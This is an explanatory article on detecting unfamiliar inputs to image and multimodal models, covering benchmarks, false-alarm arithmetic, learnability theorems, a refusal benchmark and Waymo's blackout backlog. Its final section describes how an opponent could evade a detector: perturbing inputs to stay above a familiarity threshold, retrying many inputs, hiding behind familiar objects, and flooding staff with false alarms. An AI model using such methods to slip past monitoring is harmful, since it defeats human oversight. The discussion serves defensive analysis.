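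*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on a strong image classifier trained on ImageNet. For each set of novel images, the table gives the FPR95, in per cent, of the detector that did best on that set.

| Novel images | Accepted as familiar |
|---|---|
| Plants (iNaturalist) | 1.2 |
| NINCO | 16.9 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8 |
| Places | 25.3 |
| Species | 40.2 |
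| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0 |

These figures are somewhat optimistic, since nobody knows in advance which of 21 detectors will do best on the novel inputs that actually arrive.

Fi-ImageNet-1k, the hardest set, consists of 655 mislabelled ImageNet pictures that belong to none of ImageNet's categories. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, under the label "electric ray". More than half show a close relative of the category in the label, such as a different breed. People had already mistaken these pictures for familiar ones, so they are harder than most novel pictures. The AUROC on this set was 84.2%, but the detector let through nearly two-thirds of the novel images.

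Image-text matching worked better when it was given better names to compare images with. Rozumnyi and colleagues had a language model list 20 close relatives of each ImageNet category, and the FPR95 with SigLIP 2 fell to 51.3%. With the correct names of the novel objects instead, it fell to 6.0%. The encoder could evidently distinguish most of these objects from the known categories, but the detector lacked the right names for the comparison. *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) attributes more of the failure to the matching scores, which become unreliable when the images shift. Both explanations may be right for different inputs, because the Fi-ImageNet-1k pictures come from the same source as the familiar ones and differ mainly in what they show.

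MM-OOD did well with short lists of categories. When 10 ImageNet categories were familiar and 20 similar ones were novel, or vice versa, its FPR95 averaged 4.5%, compared with 6.7% for an earlier method that used only text to imagine outliers. With all 1,000 ImageNet categories, it accepted 57% to 60% of novel images. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports 21.6% with the same categories and four sources of novel images. That method used a larger encoder, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but it gives little reason to think imagined outliers work better for long lists. MM-OOD's main tests used LLaVA-1.5-7B, and a current model might suggest better names.

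A detector's results on one set of familiar images are a poor guide to its results on another. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, tested seven detectors on 17 datasets, and every detector had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one. They explain this with two properties of the matching scores. Level is the strength of the best match, and sharpness is how far the best match exceeds the average:

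level = max(m₁, …, m_K)
sharpness = max(m₁, …, m_K) − average(m₁, …, m_K)

Softmax confidence does not depend on level, because lowering every match score by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. On a dataset of bird species, where level separated familiar from novel pictures almost perfectly, a confidence score accepted 23% of the novel pictures, while a score based on level accepted only 2%. On ImageNet, sharpness separated familiar from novel pictures better than level did. Adding names from a general dictionary lowered FPR95 by 13.1 points on ImageNet but raised it by 38.4 points on handwritten digits, because the dictionary's names did little to distinguish digits from other images.

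De la Jara and colleagues then counted an input as familiar only if it looked familiar by all three measures: level, sharpness and the original score. This reduced the average FPR95 of one confidence-based detector from 42.6% to 30.5%. Developers still need to test a detector on the images their own system will receive.

In all these tests, a picture counts as novel if it belongs to none of a fixed list of categories, even if similar pictures were common in the model's training data. SigLIP 2, for example, may have trained on many pictures of Denison barbs. The results therefore show how well a system can recognise that a picture falls outside its assigned task. They are weaker evidence about a general-purpose model, which has no fixed list of categories.

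### Five hundred false alarms for each real case

A detector with an FPR95 of 5% would be better than most of those above. It would catch 95% of novel inputs and raise a false alarm on 5% of familiar ones. Suppose one input in 10,000 is novel. Among a million inputs, 100 are then novel and 999,900 are familiar, and the detector produces

0.95 × 100 = 95 correct alarms
0.05 × 999,900 ≈ 50,000 false alarms

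That is about 500 false alarms for each novel input, and only 0.19% of the alarms are real. If a person needs one minute to check each alarm, finding the 95 real cases takes about 835 hours.

The same detector would be much more useful if novel inputs were common. If one input in 20 were novel, half of its alarms would be real. If only one in 10,000 were novel, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01% for half of the alarms to be real. A developer can lower the rate by moving the threshold, but the detector then misses more novel inputs. FPR95 fixes the false-alarm rate at 5%, so it doesn't measure how many more the detector would miss.

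Sending every flagged input to a second detector would help if the two made independent mistakes. With the same error rates, the pair would raise 0.05 × 0.05 × 9,999 ≈ 25 false alarms for each novel input and still catch 90% of the novel ones. But both detectors may wrongly flag the same blurred photograph of a dog, so the real improvement is probably smaller.

If one alarm in 527 is real and the model would get every novel input wrong, having a person check every alarm is worthwhile when the harm from one wrong answer outweighs the effort of 527 checks. That may be true for a medical scan, but hardly for a caption on a holiday photograph. A self-driving car may also have to brake or stop while it waits for a person to answer.

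### What no detector can learn

A developer can train a detector on familiar inputs but can't collect every kind of novel input in advance. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang, Li and colleagues extend their 2022 theorems about when such a detector can succeed. They consider a set of possible situations, each with its own distributions of familiar and novel inputs. They call detection learnable if a single method, given enough familiar examples, comes as close as desired to the lowest possible error in every situation in the set.

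A system cannot, in general, learn to tell that an input is unfamiliar if familiar and novel inputs can overlap. Suppose 1% of the training photographs show dogs that look exactly like wolves, and real wolves count as novel. The detector should accept wolf-like pictures if most of those it receives in use show dogs, and flag them if most show wolves. The training photographs are the same in both cases, so no method can learn from them which to do.

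Detecting unfamiliar inputs can be impossible even when they don't overlap with familiar ones. Fang and colleagues proved that, without overlap, detectors built from a standard kind of neural network can learn to do it only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital pictures is finite, but for colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels it is 256^150,528, which is too large for this to help in practice.

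Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened this result to cover any detector, however many examples it gets. Any finite set of examples is consistent with endlessly many boundaries between familiar and novel inputs, and a detector has no basis for choosing among them. They also found a useful exception. If every novel input is more than some known distance τ from every possible familiar one, a detector can follow a simple rule:

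accept x if some training example is within τ of x, and flag it otherwise

This rule never accepts a novel input, and its false alarms become rarer as training examples fill the familiar region. But if that region is ten times as wide as τ in each of d dimensions, filling it takes about 10^d examples, the same exponential growth that makes full coverage impossible. The gap between familiar and novel inputs may also be tiny, since an image of a five-legged dog can be very close in pixel values to one of a four-legged dog.

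These theorems are about detectors that must succeed in every situation under consideration, so they don't predict that a particular detector will fail on a particular camera. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work in practice because real data and the usual tests have favourable properties, such as clear gaps. Fang and colleagues advise against expecting one detector to work everywhere, which is consistent with the results on 17 datasets.

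### Declining a question the picture can't answer

A multimodal model can also abstain without a separate detector, by saying that it can't answer. *MMOOC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on this with more than 41,000 pairs of images and questions. The test concerns whether the image supports an answer, not whether it is unfamiliar. For example, a question about the colour of a man's hat has no answer if the image is an ordinary photograph of a man without a hat.

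Some of the questions are unanswerable because they assume something false, depend on a hidden part of the scene or need background information that the picture lacks. Others can be answered despite a distraction, such as a question that asks what is on the table "at this formal dinner event" when the picture shows a beach, or one that asks what a person is doing and what the weather is like when only the activity is visible. A model that refused every odd question would do well on the unanswerable questions but badly on the answerable ones.

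For unanswerable questions, the score is the average of the refusal rate and a grade for how well the model explained its refusal. For answerable ones, it is the average of accuracy and a similar grade. Three other AI models did the grading. The table shows the scores as percentages, averaged over all question formats and categories.

| Model | Unanswerable questions | Answerable questions with a distraction |
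|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 60.3 | 79.1 |
| o1 | 51.9 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4o | 44.2 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 40.8 | 84.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25.1 | 52.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.3 | 58.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4.9 | 40.6 |

Of the 18 models, Gemma-4-26B was the best at refusing and Qwen3.5-27B was the best at answering, so neither ability guarantees the other. Questions about depth, hidden objects and physical outcomes were among the hardest to refuse correctly. One example is asking which cup is behind a plate when the picture doesn't make this clear.

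The low scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 are surprising, because both are newer than GPT-4o and both also did badly on answerable questions. Part of the reason may be that their style of answer did poorly with the graders. Gemma's lead also calls for caution, because when Zhu and colleagues gave the models only the questions, Gemma-4-26B refused 92% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 4%. Refusing makes sense without a picture, but a high rate can also mean that a model is generally cautious or that the wording reveals which questions are unanswerable. None of the tested models is among the strongest of late 2026.

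Further training improved refusals but had drawbacks. The researchers trained three small models either on examples of good responses or on pairs of better and worse responses. The table shows, in per cent, the grade for refusals, accuracy on the answerable questions and accuracy on MMStar, a general test of multimodal ability.

| Model | Further training | Refusal grade | Answerable questions | MMStar |
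|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | None | 14.5 | 76.0 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Good examples | 27.0 | 90.0 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Pairs | 20.5 | 79.5 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 43.0 | 82.0 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Good examples | 49.5 | 84.0 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Pairs | 44.5 | 80.5 | 63.5 |
| InternVL3-2B | None | 27.5 | 82.0 | 60.8 |
| InternVL3-2B | Good examples | 41.0 | 80.0 | 56.4 |
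| InternVL3-2B | Pairs | 31.0 | 81.5 | 58.6 |

Training on good examples raised the refusal grade by 6.5 to 13.5 points. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by two points at most and rose by 14 in one case, so the models did not learn to refuse everything. But their MMStar scores fell by about four to five points, and even the best refusal grade stayed below 50%.

Telling Qwen3-VL-8B to refuse when necessary improved its refusals but made it do worse on questions it could have answered. Asking it to reason step by step gave a better balance between refusing and answering.

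### When every car asks for help at once

Abstention works only if someone is available to take over. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025), and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had prepared for this. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat dark lights as four-way stops, but a car sometimes requests human confirmation of its choice.

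The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo says this caused "a concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation, and the resulting backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion. Fortune describes cars that stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. Waymo suspended the service and told its cars to pull over. Its account doesn't include the number of requests or how long the cars waited.

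The cars did detect that something was unusual, but they all detected it at the same time. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 1% chance of needing help in any minute, and each request takes a person one minute. If the requests are independent, about ten arrive per minute and more than 25 almost never do, so a staff of 25 is enough. If a power cut makes half the cars request help at once, the same staff faces 500 requests, and the last car waits 20 minutes. Even an accurate average rate of requests doesn't reveal this risk.

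According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some waiting robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to move particular cars first. That is hard to arrange if the system treats each car as a separate case.

Waymo said it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". It had introduced the confirmation checks early on, out of caution, and now wanted to adapt them to its larger fleet. Fewer requests mean shorter queues, but the cars then make more decisions without human confirmation in the conditions where Waymo had wanted a person to check.

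A fix for power cuts doesn't prepare driverless cars for other unusual events. *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and needed towing. The city's mayor then asked for statewide standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). By August the cars were in 15 US cities and kept encountering situations they had "no script to handle" (The Star, *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, 2026). In November, California's motor vehicle department ordered Waymo off the state's freeways after encounters with construction zones (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026).

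### Inputs made to look familiar

An opponent who knows about a detector can include it in the attack. Without one, they look for a change δ that makes the model answer wrongly. With one, they need a change that also satisfies

s(x + δ) ≥ threshold

where s is the familiarity score. The extra condition makes the search harder, but the opponent still has a great many pixel values to adjust. Some attacks may meet the condition without trying. Jia and colleagues' altered photographs have vectors like those of ordinary pictures, so a detector that relied on similar vectors would probably score them as familiar. When familiar and altered pictures produce the same vectors, no threshold on those vectors can separate them.

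Repeated attempts also help an opponent. If a detector catches 95% of novel inputs and its misses are independent, someone who tries 60 different novel pictures has about a 95% chance that at least one goes undetected.

Some attacks don't need an unfamiliar picture. A cardboard box is a common object, so a camera system could correctly score it as familiar and still miss the Marine underneath. A detector may also classify a printed sign in plain English as entirely normal. An opponent could also trigger alarms deliberately to keep the staff busy while something else gets past them.

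Inputs that are unfamiliar by accident are easier to catch because nobody has adjusted them to pass the detector. A picture taken through a broken lens or sent to the wrong system will often look very different from the usual inputs, and detectors work best when the difference is large. The classifier that let through 65% of the Fi-ImageNet-1k pictures let through only 1.2% of the plant pictures.

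Detectors can also reveal a change in a whole stream of inputs, even if they are unreliable on single ones. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate flags about 50 of every 1,000 familiar inputs, give or take seven. If it flags 100, chance is a very unlikely explanation. A detector that catches 95% of novel inputs would flag that many when only about one input in 18 was novel. An operator who pooled the alarms from a fleet of cars could recognise a city-wide power cut from the first few dozen cars and send the whole fleet one instruction, instead of answering each car separately.
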